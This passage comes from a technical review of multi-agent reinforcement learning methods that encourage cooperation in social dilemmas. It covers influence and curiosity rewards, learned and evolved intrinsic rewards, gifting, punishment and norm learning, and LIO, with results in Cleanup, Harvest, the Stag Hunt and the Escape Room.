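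The expected influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. In this example, the reward is highest when k cooperates half the time. If both players move at once in a single round, j can't respond to k, so the influence reward is zero and the dilemma is unchanged.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward with groups of five agents. In the first, the training program read the other agents' policies directly, and the agents that received the influence reward could influence only those that did not. In the second, every agent sent a symbol that the others saw one step later, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used those predictions to estimate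 its own influence on any agent it could see, so it needed no access to another agent's policy or reward.

| Agents | Cleanup: collective return | Harvest: collective return |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, policies known | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, actions predicted | 392 | 588 |

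Every version did better than agents with no intrinsic reward, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Yang and colleagues noted from the published learning curves for Cleanup that inequity-averse agents reached a score of about 250 in roughly half the training steps that influence agents took to reach 200. The Harvest results leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having fewer pickers inflates the score.

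One run in Cleanup shows how influence can help. A single agent had the influence reward, and it learned to move only when going after an apple. The others could therefore infer from its movements whether there were apples outside their view, and an agent at the river could use that information to decide whether to keep cleaning.

### Helpful and harmful influence

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward applies whether or not the influence benefits anyone, so the formula doesn't distinguish between helping another agent and getting in its way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others uncooperatively, and that the result may depend on the task and the weight of the influence reward.

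They also tested an agent that could either eat apples or release another agent from a box. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, but it never did so without the reward. However, helping was the only way to have a large influence in this test. An agent that could lock the other one in might earn a similar reward for doing that.

Jaques and colleagues describe how Guckelsberger and colleagues tried to use a related reward to build a hostile video-game opponent, one that sought control over the player's next state while reducing the player's own control. Agents that sought control over the player mostly stayed near the player.

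Influence through messages is safer, because the listener can ignore them. The listener's actions are trained only on its environment reward, so it should learn to respond to a message only if doing so helps it. Across 100 training conditions, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are consistent with the argument but don't prove it, since a training condition that helps agents learn could increase both their response to messages and their reward. The protection also depends on repeated contact, because a speaker that lies loses its influence over time. An agent that meets a listener only once doesn't have this reason to be honest.

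The influence reward changes only the influencer's own reward, so it can harm other agents only through the influencer's actions and messages. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of manipulation among learning agents, overstates the similarity when it groups this reward with methods that let agents change one another's rewards. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), agents instead reciprocate through their influence on one another's returns. An agent's effect on another's return can be good or bad, and the size of a behavioural change doesn't show which.

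### Influence combined with curiosity

A curiosity reward is an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It helps when the environment rarely gives a reward, or when a small immediate reward draws agents away from a better plan. In a small environment, an agent can count its visits N to each state and receive 1/√N, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. In a larger one, it can learn to predict what it will see and receive a reward when the prediction is wrong. However, random noise, such as television static, stays unpredictable and can keep rewarding the agent indefinitely. Random network distillation reduces this problem by having the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised neural network, which is usually harder for unfamiliar observations.

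Several agents together have far more possible states to explore, and they may reach some of them only by coordinating. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, therefore combine curiosity with influence. Agent j receives

$$r_j = \sum_{k \neq j}\Big[\alpha\,PI_{j\to k} + \beta\,PI_{j\to k}\,r_k + \gamma\,VI_{j\to k}\Big]$$

where α, β and γ are weights.

- The **α term** uses policy influence, PI, which is the effect of j's information on k's choice of action. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure, this is essentially the reward of Jaques and colleagues.
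- The **β term** multiplies that influence by r_k, a weighted sum of k's environment reward and curiosity reward. Agent j shares in k's result to the extent that it affected k's choice.
- The **γ term** uses value influence, VI, which is the return k expects with j's information minus the return it would expect without it.

The β and γ terms can penalise harmful influence, but the β term depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every payoff is zero or negative. If PI is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the β term can never be positive, so j is best off having no influence, even if it could improve k's result from −3 to −1. The γ term avoids this problem because it compares k's prospects with and without j's information.

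Kölle and colleagues call this peer incentivization because they think of k as rewarding j for leading it to something new or valuable. In the formula, though, k doesn't decide to give anything and loses nothing. The training program computes j's reward from k's policy, rewards and value estimates, so it is an intrinsic reward that uses other agents' data, not an incentive that one agent sends to another.

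The test environment, Consume/Explore, has four agents, each with its own production line. An agent gets a reward of 1 for consuming an item. Exploring gives no immediate reward, but 2,000 successful explorations raise production for everyone by one level. Success is guaranteed only when at least two agents explore at the same time. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so a lone agent could raise production by two levels at most. The agents exchange messages, and the PIMAEX reward is used to train only their choice of message. Their other actions are trained on environment reward and curiosity.

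Kölle and colleagues compared agents using one of the three PIMAEX terms at a time with two baselines: PPO, a standard policy-gradient learner, and PPO with curiosity. Plain PPO got worse during training. Adding curiosity improved performance, and adding any of the PIMAEX terms improved it further. The β agents had the highest total return and the most consistent results. Two of them did most of the exploring while the other two mainly consumed. The α agents explored the most, although they received no share of other agents' curiosity rewards.

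These results come from three random seeds and one simple task. The comparison also did not include agents that could send messages but received no influence reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from being able to communicate.

### Searching for a useful reward by gradient

Rewards for influence and curiosity are a designer's guesses about what will help an agent learn. In the optimal-reward framework, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2010, the reward is found by search instead. For a given agent and environment, the optimal intrinsic reward is the one that leads the agent to earn the most environment reward after learning from it. An agent with limited memory, data or computing power may do better with a reward that differs from the task's own. Unlike potential-based shaping, this framework allows the intrinsic reward to change which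 policy is optimal if the agent would never have found the original optimal policy.

The first searches tried every reward in a set of candidates, which is impractical for large problems. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found a way to improve the intrinsic reward by gradient while the agent learns. If θ are the policy's parameters and η those of the intrinsic reward, each round has two updates:

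$$\theta' = \theta + a\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{env+int}}(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + b\,\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{env}}(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

Here J is the expected return, and a and b are step sizes. The policy learns from both the intrinsic and environment rewards. The algorithm then computes how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the new policy, and how that policy change would have affected the environment reward alone.

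In a social dilemma, a learned reward solves the dilemma only if J in the second update is a collective objective. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives an intrinsic reward η for cooperating. Raising η always makes its next policy more cooperative. If J is the agent's own environment reward, the update will lower η, because cooperating reduces that reward by 1. If J is the collective return, the update will raise η, because cooperating adds 1 to the combined reward. Once η exceeds 1, the agent learns to cooperate.

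Zheng and colleagues studied single agents, where this conflict doesn't arise. They found improvements in most of their tests on Atari video games and simulated robots. In the Atari tests, they reported the best of up to 24 settings for the new method but used fixed settings for the baseline, which probably makes the improvement look larger.

*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to teams that receive a single shared reward. Each agent learns its own intrinsic reward, which the algorithm adjusts to increase the team's reward. In the StarCraft II battles used for testing, this can help distinguish a unit that contributed to a win from one that did nothing. Because the agents' interests don't conflict, success in these battles is little evidence that the method would work in social dilemmas.

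### Evolving a reward

An evolutionary algorithm can also search for an intrinsic reward, without calculating how the reward changes the policy. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) gave each agent a small neural network that turned all the players' recent or expected rewards into an intrinsic reward. The agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning, while the reward networks changed more slowly through copying and mutation. The networks could come to resemble inequity aversion without anyone setting their weights by hand.

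The method depends on which networks get copied. If agents meet at random and selection favours those with the highest individual return, networks that encourage cooperation are at a disadvantage. One remedy is to match cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperators then get −1 each and the defectors −2, so selection favours cooperation. This matching requires a reliable signal of which agents cooperate, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

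The other remedy is to give all five players in an episode the same reward network but separate policies. Policies are selected for individual return, and the reward network is selected for collective return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network that makes both players cooperate would score −2, while one that makes both defect would score −4. Wang and colleagues report that this approach resolved both Cleanup and Harvest. The approach requires a designer who can impose the same reward on everyone.

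### Learning from ranked episodes

The search for a reward can use an objective other than a sum of rewards. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) learn a reward from whole episodes ranked by how well the group withstands disruption. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random in a small version of Harvest, with apples suddenly removed halfway through. For each episode, they compared consumption, remaining apples, inequality and time between meals with what would have happened without the disruption.

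They combined the results with a harmonic mean, which penalises a poor result on any one measure. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. An algorithm then searched for a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked episodes. The agents later trained on this function and never received the resilience score itself.

Some of the learned rewards produced agents that preserved the apples but ate few of them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues selected a version that adds each agent's ordinary reward for eating and relies on six hand-picked features, such as the number of apples left and the distance from each agent to the nearest one. In a test with three new disruptions, its agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than the baselines, and ate more in total. They scored significantly higher on resilience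 than PPO agents, but not significantly higher than agents trained with QMIX, a method for cooperative teams.

Four agents on a larger map ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes with the learned reward, compared with 25 of 50 with ordinary PPO. The improvement in resilience was not statistically significant. The method requires access to the full state of the environment and the time each disruption begins, so applying it outside a simulation would take further work.

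### Inferring altruism from behaviour

An observer may face the reverse problem of inferring what reward an agent is pursuing. Suppose an agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It may be adding its partner's reward to its own, or it may be indifferent to its partner but receive an intrinsic reward of 2 for cooperating. Both rewards make cooperating better than defecting by 1, so agents with either one would behave identically in this game, but they might treat a partner very differently in another.

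Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study when an observer can tell such agents apart. Their model of agent i's total reward in a group of n is

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here r_i is what the agent wants for itself, which the paper calls its intrinsic reward, and λ_i is its altruism. A selfish agent has λ_i = 0, and an agent with a negative λ_i wants others to do badly.

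An observer who watches only one group cannot tell whether an agent's reward includes potential-based bonuses, even if the observer knows every λ, because these bonuses leave behaviour unchanged. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can recover λ exactly, and r up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour, after seeing each agent in two groups whose other members create sufficiently different conditions for it. If there is one more agent than each group needs, as few as three groups may be enough. The proof assumes that agents respond to one another in equilibrium with a known level of randomness, and it is hard to check in practice whether the groups differ enough.

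Their practical method drops the equilibrium assumption. It estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which those policies are close to stable. In randomly generated three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with several, where 1 is the error expected from guessing. An alternative method that kept the equilibrium assumption had an error of 0.059 with one group, but the simulated agents satisfied that assumption exactly.

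The distinction mattered in a simulated kitchen, where Villin and Dimitrakakis observed three slightly antisocial chefs working in pairs, inferred what each wanted, and replaced one with an AI partner whose altruism they could set. When they had observed all three pairs, making the partner more altruistic helped the remaining chef almost as much as it would have if they had known the chef's true reward. A competing method failed to separate the chefs' own goals from their attitudes to one another. With that method, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made the chef do worse.

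The model assumes that agents know one another's preferences and are equally altruistic towards everyone. A conditional cooperator violates the second assumption. It would look altruistic with a cooperative partner and selfish with a defector, so no single value of λ describes it, however many groups the observer sees.

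## Giving rewards to other agents as an ordinary action

Peer incentivization lets agents decide when to reward one another, whereas social preferences and rewards for influence or curiosity must be built into the agent by a designer. The simplest version, gifting, adds a "give" action to an agent's existing actions and leaves the agent to learn when giving is worthwhile, using an ordinary learning algorithm. Lupu and Precup, who introduced gifting to multi-agent reinforcement learning, deliberately set no rule about when an agent should give.

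Gifting requires few assumptions about the agents. They can remain selfish, keep their rewards private, and have no model of how the others learn. Lupu and Precup suggest that agents could use gifts to compensate a partner for a sacrifice, buy information, or reward another agent for exploring somewhere unfamiliar. The difficulty is that the giver has to learn that these gifts are worth giving.

### Three ways to pay

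Of the three payment rules that Lupu and Precup compare, zero-sum gifting works like money, a fixed budget is closer to a government subsidy, and a replenishable budget gives more influence to agents that earn more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a gift of 1.5 would affect the giver as follows:

| Rule | Immediate effect on the giver's reward | Limit on giving | What the giver learns at once |
|---|---|---|---|
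| Zero-sum | −1.5 | None | To stop giving |
| Fixed budget | 0 | The budget for the episode | Nothing |
| Replenishable budget | 0 | A share of what it has earned | Nothing |

None of the rules gives an agent an immediate reason to give. Any benefit has to come from a change in the recipient's behaviour.

### The benefit arrives too late

Suppose the row player always defects but gives its partner a reward of 1.5 each time the partner cooperates. This is more than the 1 needed to change the partner's choice, so the partner cooperates, and both players get −1.5 instead of the −2 they would get if both defected.

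The partner needs time to learn this, however. If it starts by cooperating 10% of the time and follows the policy gradient with a step size of 0.1, it takes about 530 updates to reach 90%. Meanwhile, every gift lowers the row player's reward by 1.5, so the row player's own learning algorithm makes gifts rarer. If the row player rewards fewer than two-thirds of the partner's cooperative moves, the average gift falls below 1 and the partner no longer gains by cooperating. A learner that starts by giving at random half the time is already below that level.

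Yang and colleagues identify the delay between a gift and its effect on the recipient as the main obstacle to treating gifts as ordinary actions. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward within an episode, but a gift changes the recipient's policy only through later updates, which usually span several episodes. A higher discount factor doesn't help, because it adds weight only to later steps of the same episode. When Yang and colleagues added a give action to policy-gradient agents in the Escape Room, the agents sometimes solved the game, but the results varied widely from run to run.

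Agents can struggle to learn to give something away even when they lose nothing by it and benefit within the same episode. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave two agents a door each and a single key to share. An agent received a small reward for opening its own door, and both received a larger one if both doors were opened. The agent that used the key first had to drop it for the other, and lost nothing by doing so. Every algorithm they first tested earned the joint reward less often than agents moving at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem. Simple policy-gradient agents did much better once they could also see their own previous action, which let them connect dropping the key with the later reward. Giving another agent a reward instead of a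 key poses a similar credit-assignment problem, with a longer delay when the aim is to change that agent's policy.

### Gifting in Harvest

Zero-sum gifting was the only one of the three rules that clearly helped in Lupu and Precup's experiment. Given the delay, though, it should have been the least useful, because the giver's own learning discourages it.

Ten agents played Harvest using deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Each agent had the usual beam for removing others from play, plus a gifting beam with the same range. A gift was worth 1, split equally among all the agents in range. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, while the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected. The agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not choose to return a gift to the agent that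 gave it.

Without gifting, the harvest collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovered as agents shot one another, as in Perolat and colleagues' experiments. With either type of gifting budget, the collapse was just as large and lasted just as long. Agents with zero-sum gifting had only a brief dip and reached their best return around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. By the end of training, all four groups had similar equality and about the same number of agents in play, and almost no agent was still giving rewards.

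### How a costly action helped

Lupu and Precup's main explanation depends on accidental gifts and has little to do with generosity. Early in training, the algorithm makes agents try actions at random, so they sometimes give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, such a gift reduces the giver's reward by 1 if another agent is in range and has no effect otherwise. An agent can avoid this loss by shooting whoever is in front of it, so it has an extra incentive to learn to aim. By the time the apples start to run out, it has already learned how to reduce the number of pickers.

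The shooting data support this account. For most of the period when the other groups collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, yet they kept more of their competitors out of play. They must have been more accurate. Agents with budgets incurred no penalty for accidental gifts, so they learned less about the beams' range from giving.

The zero-sum agents may also have shown some restraint. Lupu and Precup tested agents from different stages of training with both beams switched off. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone, although they too eventually became greedy. Lupu and Precup believe the agents had used gifts to encourage this restraint, but they do not show that gifts went mainly to agents that held back. A useful control would be a beam that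 deducted 1 from its user's reward for hitting another agent but gave the target nothing. If it also prevented the collapse, the penalty alone would explain the result.

### Gifting in coordination games

Gifting can also affect which of several stable outcomes a group reaches. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studied zero-sum gifts in the Stag Hunt, where agents again get 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. In the −6 version, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner is at least ⅞ likely to hunt.

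In any single-round game, giving is provably worse for the giver than making the same move without a gift. Zero-sum gifting therefore creates no new equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. In the Stag Hunt, gifting may help agents reach mutual hunting, which is already an equilibrium. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents with gifts of 10, using 1,024 random starting points for each game. The table gives the share of runs that ended with both agents hunting.

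| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, −2 for hunting alone | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten repeated rounds, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most when hunting alone was most dangerous, but even then about four-fifths of runs ended without mutual hunting. Gifting made little difference with four players. In the safest version it seems to have been slightly harmful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra actions the agents had to explore.

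They attribute the benefit to gifts reducing the recipient's risk, which makes it more willing to hunt. This can't fully explain the benefit in a single round, because both players choose at the same time and an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift raises the value of both actions equally, so it drops out of the recipient's policy gradient, and the only remaining effect is the reward the giver loses.

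The reward an agent loses by giving can still favour hunting. In the −6 version, suppose each agent hunts without giving 50% of the time, forages without giving 10%, and hunts or forages with a gift 20% each. Its partner then hunts 70% of the time, so hunting is worth −0.4 on average and foraging is worth 1. If the game had no gifts, an agent facing this partner would move towards foraging. With gifts, giving lowers the agent's average reward to −3.98, before counting what it receives. Hunting without a gift beats that average by 3.58 and foraging without one beats it by 4.98. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by how often the agent takes the action, so hunting gains more, at 1.79 against 0.50 for foraging. If both agents start this way, they end up hunting together.

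The large gifts therefore strengthen whichever ordinary action the agent already prefers, and would strengthen foraging in an agent that preferred it. Wang and colleagues also calculated the effect with exact policy gradients and found that larger gifts helped more, which fits this explanation. Their experiments used a different learning rule, so the cause there may differ. In the repeated game, an agent could also base its gifts on its partner's previous move, so a gift could reward hunting.

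### A test from 2026

In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested gifting in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Their agents used simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks. Each episode had 50 rounds. Each gift was worth 1, and agents with a budget could give up to 10 per episode.

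In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifting soon stopped giving and defected, like agents with no gifting. Agents with a gifting budget cooperated for brief periods but still did poorly. The budget also worked somewhat better than zero-sum gifting in the other two games, whereas zero-sum gifting worked better in Harvest. This is consistent with zero-sum gifting having helped in Harvest by teaching agents to shoot, since these three games have no beam.

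The small gifts may also have contributed to the failure. Altmann and colleagues point out that several peer-incentive methods, including gifting, use a value of 1 without analysing whether it suits the game. Kölle and colleagues' agents chose their gifts after seeing the previous round's moves, so a reward for cooperating arrived a round late. With their discount factor of 0.9, a gift of 1 was worth only 0.9 when the recipient chose its move, less than the 1 an agent gives up by cooperating under the payoffs used here. Wang and colleagues' gifts in the Stag Hunt were ten times as large. Kölle and colleagues' quantum learners also struggled in Harvest, which was tested without gifting, so their results are weak evidence about gifting with ordinary neural networks.

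### Punishment as an action

An agent can also influence another by sending it a negative reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty above 1 for defecting changes the partner's best move just as a gift above 1 for cooperating does. A giver has to keep giving up reward after its partner has learned to cooperate, whereas a punisher gives up reward only when its partner defects. A successful threat therefore takes almost no reward to maintain, but penalties can destroy a lot of reward before the agents learn. Punishment has the same delay as gifting, and agents can free-ride on others who punish.

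Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, gave five agents separate networks for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, deciding whether to punish and, in some versions, choosing a partner. Agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment) or a member of a pair they were not in (third-party punishment). Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and its target's by 3, but an agent that punished a defector got back 7 or 12, depending on the version. Punishing a defector also raised the punisher's reputation, while punishing a cooperator lowered it.

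Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. Direct punishment produced the highest total reward, and partner selection and reputation made it more effective. Punishment can therefore support cooperation, but the rules of this experiment made that considerably easier. With a refund of 12, an agent that punished a defector immediately gained 2, so it did not need to learn that punishment would improve future behaviour. With a refund of 7, the punisher lost 3 each time and had to rely on the benefits of a good reputation.

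### Learning norms from public sanctions

Even when agents are willing to punish, they may disagree about what deserves punishment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let every agent see who punished whom and in what circumstances, while rewards and policies stayed private. Each agent learned in three steps:

1. It trained a classifier, a network that sorts examples into categories, to predict from an image whether the group would punish an agent in that situation.
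2. It received an intrinsic reward for punishing when the classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty for punishing when it didn't.
3. It learned from its total reward both when to punish and how to avoid being punished.

One of the two test games had 16 agents and three colours of berry. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it occupied, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, and all of them preferred eating to planting. The other game was a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on removing one type. In both games, an agent's colour showed what work it had done recently, which made free riders easy to spot. The first hit from the punishment beam froze its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards reduced the target's reward by 10 and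 removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned higher collective returns in both games, even after counting the fines. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Cleanup, so the improvement came from how agents used punishment rather than from punishing less. In Cleanup, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents that saw every sanction.

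The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to appear early in training. In some runs of the berry game, the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The classifier also had to stop learning after a fixed period. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue in Cleanup, the collective return rose quickly and then fell. The return may have fallen because, once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped labelling it as disapproved.

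Public sanctions helped the agents agree on whom to punish, but the intrinsic reward gave them the motive. A designer must build in this reward, as with a social preference, so the experiment does not show that selfish agents would learn to punish for the group's benefit.

### Rewards and punishments among language models

Language models can reward and punish other agents without first being trained on the game's rewards, because they can follow its written rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. In each round, agents could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Agents in the group that allowed sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could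 keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another agent one token or took away three.

Models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 to 12.6 for reasoning models. Nearly all the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people in an earlier, similar experiment did the reverse. The models date from the period of GPT-4o and o1. They were following prompts and had no training on the game's payoffs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning would teach an agent to give.

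Punishment can also fail because agents aim it at the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added costly punishment to a public goods game and found that it slightly reduced contributions. Agents that contributed more received more punishment. Retaliation doesn't seem to explain this, because the amount of punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with the amount it gave out in the next.

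## Learning what to pay from its effect on the recipient's learning

An agent that gives rewards as an ordinary action rarely learns whether they worked, because the recipient changes its behaviour only in later episodes. Yang and colleagues designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) to account for this delay. In LIO, a reward-giver lets the recipients learn from its rewards, plays with them again, and then calculates how different rewards would have changed its own reward from the environment.

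Each LIO agent has two neural networks. One is an ordinary policy, which trains on the environment reward plus any rewards from other agents. The other is an incentive function, which takes in the agent's observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a reward for each of them but not for the agent itself.

### One round of training

1. All the agents play an episode, during which the incentive functions pay out rewards.
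2. Each recipient updates its policy by policy gradient on its total reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its environment return in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

For the last step, the giver has to differentiate its own return through the recipients' updates. Let η_i be the parameters of i's incentive function and θ′_j the parameters of j's policy after its update. Then

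$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i^{\text{env}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_j'\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_j'} J_i^{\text{env}}, \qquad \nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_j' = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j}\log \pi_j(a_t^j\mid o_t^j)\,\big(\nabla_{\eta_i} G_t^j\big)^{\top}$$

The first factor in the sum, given by the second equation, is the effect of a small change in i's payments on j's new policy. Payments affect j's update only through j's return G, which includes them, so the derivative is simple to compute. The other factor is the effect of a change in j's policy on i's environment return. Agent i estimates it from the second episode with an ordinary policy gradient that combines j's action probabilities with i's rewards. A payment grows if it makes j do more of something that helps i.

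Zheng and colleagues used the same chain of derivatives to learn an intrinsic reward, but that reward trained the agent that produced it. Yang and colleagues also tried skipping the second episode and reusing the first with a statistical correction. With this version, the giver earned less reward and gave away more than necessary, and results varied more between runs.

### What a payment costs the giver

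The incentive function maximises

$$J_i^{\text{env}} - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j\neq i} |r_{i\to j}^t|$$

where α sets how heavily payments count. The policy's reward contains no such deduction, because the policy doesn't decide what to pay. Suppose the door agent in the Escape Room pays the lever agent 2 while walking through the door. If the policy bore the cost, walking through the door would seem to be worth 8 instead of 10, although the agent would have paid the same 2 had it stayed where it was. When giving is one of the policy's own actions, the policy should bear the cost.

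The weight α is hard to set. If it is too large, payments shrink to zero before anyone has learned from them. If it is zero, the giver may pay for behaviour that does not benefit it. Yang and colleagues generally found that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked. In the Escape Room they set α to 1 but trained the cost term separately, with a learning rate a tenth as large.

Incentives in LIO also range from zero to a cap, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so agents can't penalise each other. Whoever chooses the cap has to know roughly how much reward an agent gives up by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues criticise peer-incentive methods for depending on fixed values like these when the environment's rewards may change.

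### The Prisoner's Dilemma

When one agent gives another part of its own reward for cooperating, both benefit if the amount is between 1, which the recipient loses by cooperating, and 2, which the giver gains.

Suppose that in a single round the giver pays η_C for cooperation and η_D for defection. The recipient's probability of cooperating, θ, then changes to

$$\theta' = \theta + \beta(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

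The giver's environment return rises by 2 per unit increase in θ′, so the gradient of that return is 2β with respect to η_C and −2β with respect to η_D. The giver therefore keeps raising the reward for cooperation and lowering the reward for defection until the gap between them exceeds 1 and the recipient moves towards cooperation. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

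Suppose the recipient starts at 50% cooperation with β = 0.1. Both payments start at 1.5, and each round the payment for cooperation rises by 0.1 and the payment for defection falls by 0.1. Cooperation first drops to 20%, because the gap between the payments is still too small, and then climbs to 100% at the fifteenth update. By then the giver is paying 2.9 for cooperation and 0.1 for defection. It gains only 2 from the recipient's cooperation, so a giver that had to fund the payment from its own reward would be better off paying nothing.

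The proof leaves out the cost of giving rewards, and the experiments on this game set α to zero. They show that a giver can learn which behaviour to reward, but not that it can cover the cost of doing so.

With the cost included, the gradient for η_C becomes 2β − αθ. It is negative for any α over 0.4 at the starting point above, and for any α over 0.2 once the recipient always cooperates. A giver that counted its payments in full (α = 1) would immediately start reducing them. The objective weighs a whole episode's payments against the benefit of only one learning step, even though the recipient's new behaviour may last much longer. Yang and colleagues suggest differentiating through several consecutive updates of the recipient, which would capture more of the benefit.

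Their experiments used a repeated version in which agents see the previous round's moves. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round. (When one LIO agent played an ordinary learner, only the ordinary learner ended up cooperating.)

### Escape Room and Cleanup

In the Escape Room, any agent could give rewards to any other. Over 20 runs, LIO agents approached the maximum collective return of 9 with two players and 8 with three. They also did well with five players, three of whom had to pull the lever. The agents that ended up at the lever received rewards from other agents for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions.

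None of the agents with a give-reward action solved the game reliably. These included ordinary policy-gradient agents, with either fixed or adjustable reward amounts, and agents trained with LOLA, an earlier method that takes another agent's learning into account.

A second experiment fixed the roles, as in the lever-and-door example at the start, and made the lever agent an ordinary learner. With a LIO agent at the door, the pair's reward soon came close to 9. LOLA succeeded in only 2 of 20 runs. Another baseline kept its rule for giving rewards fixed over many of the recipient's episodes before measuring the result. It also improved, but more slowly. This supports the view that ordinary learning fails because a reward's effect on the recipient is delayed.

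The lever agent in this experiment ended with an average reward slightly below zero. As it explored less, it kept pulling the lever even when the reward it received from the other agent didn't offset the penalty of 1. A giver can therefore give less than the penalty to a recipient that has stopped trying alternatives, and the recipient may still act.

Yang and colleagues ran two agents five times on each of two small Cleanup maps. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more than ordinary learners did, whether or not those learners could give rewards, and approached the score of a central learner trained on the joint reward. The ordinary learners cleaned the river, but then both went after the apples.

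LIO also beat inequity-averse agents, which were penalized only for earning more than the other agent. The penalty had a weight of 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had used for groups of five. A weight tuned for two agents might have narrowed the gap.

Yang and colleagues then paired a trained harvester with scripted partners to test which actions it would reward. At several points in the first 35,000 episodes, it rewarded successful cleaning more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses as well, probably because its training partner no longer missed, which left it no examples of misses to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues' punishment classifier may have failed for the same reason. In one run, a cleaner temporarily stopped working after receiving mistaken rewards. Keeping some random exploration throughout training helps to prevent this.

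### Paying compared with shaping through actions

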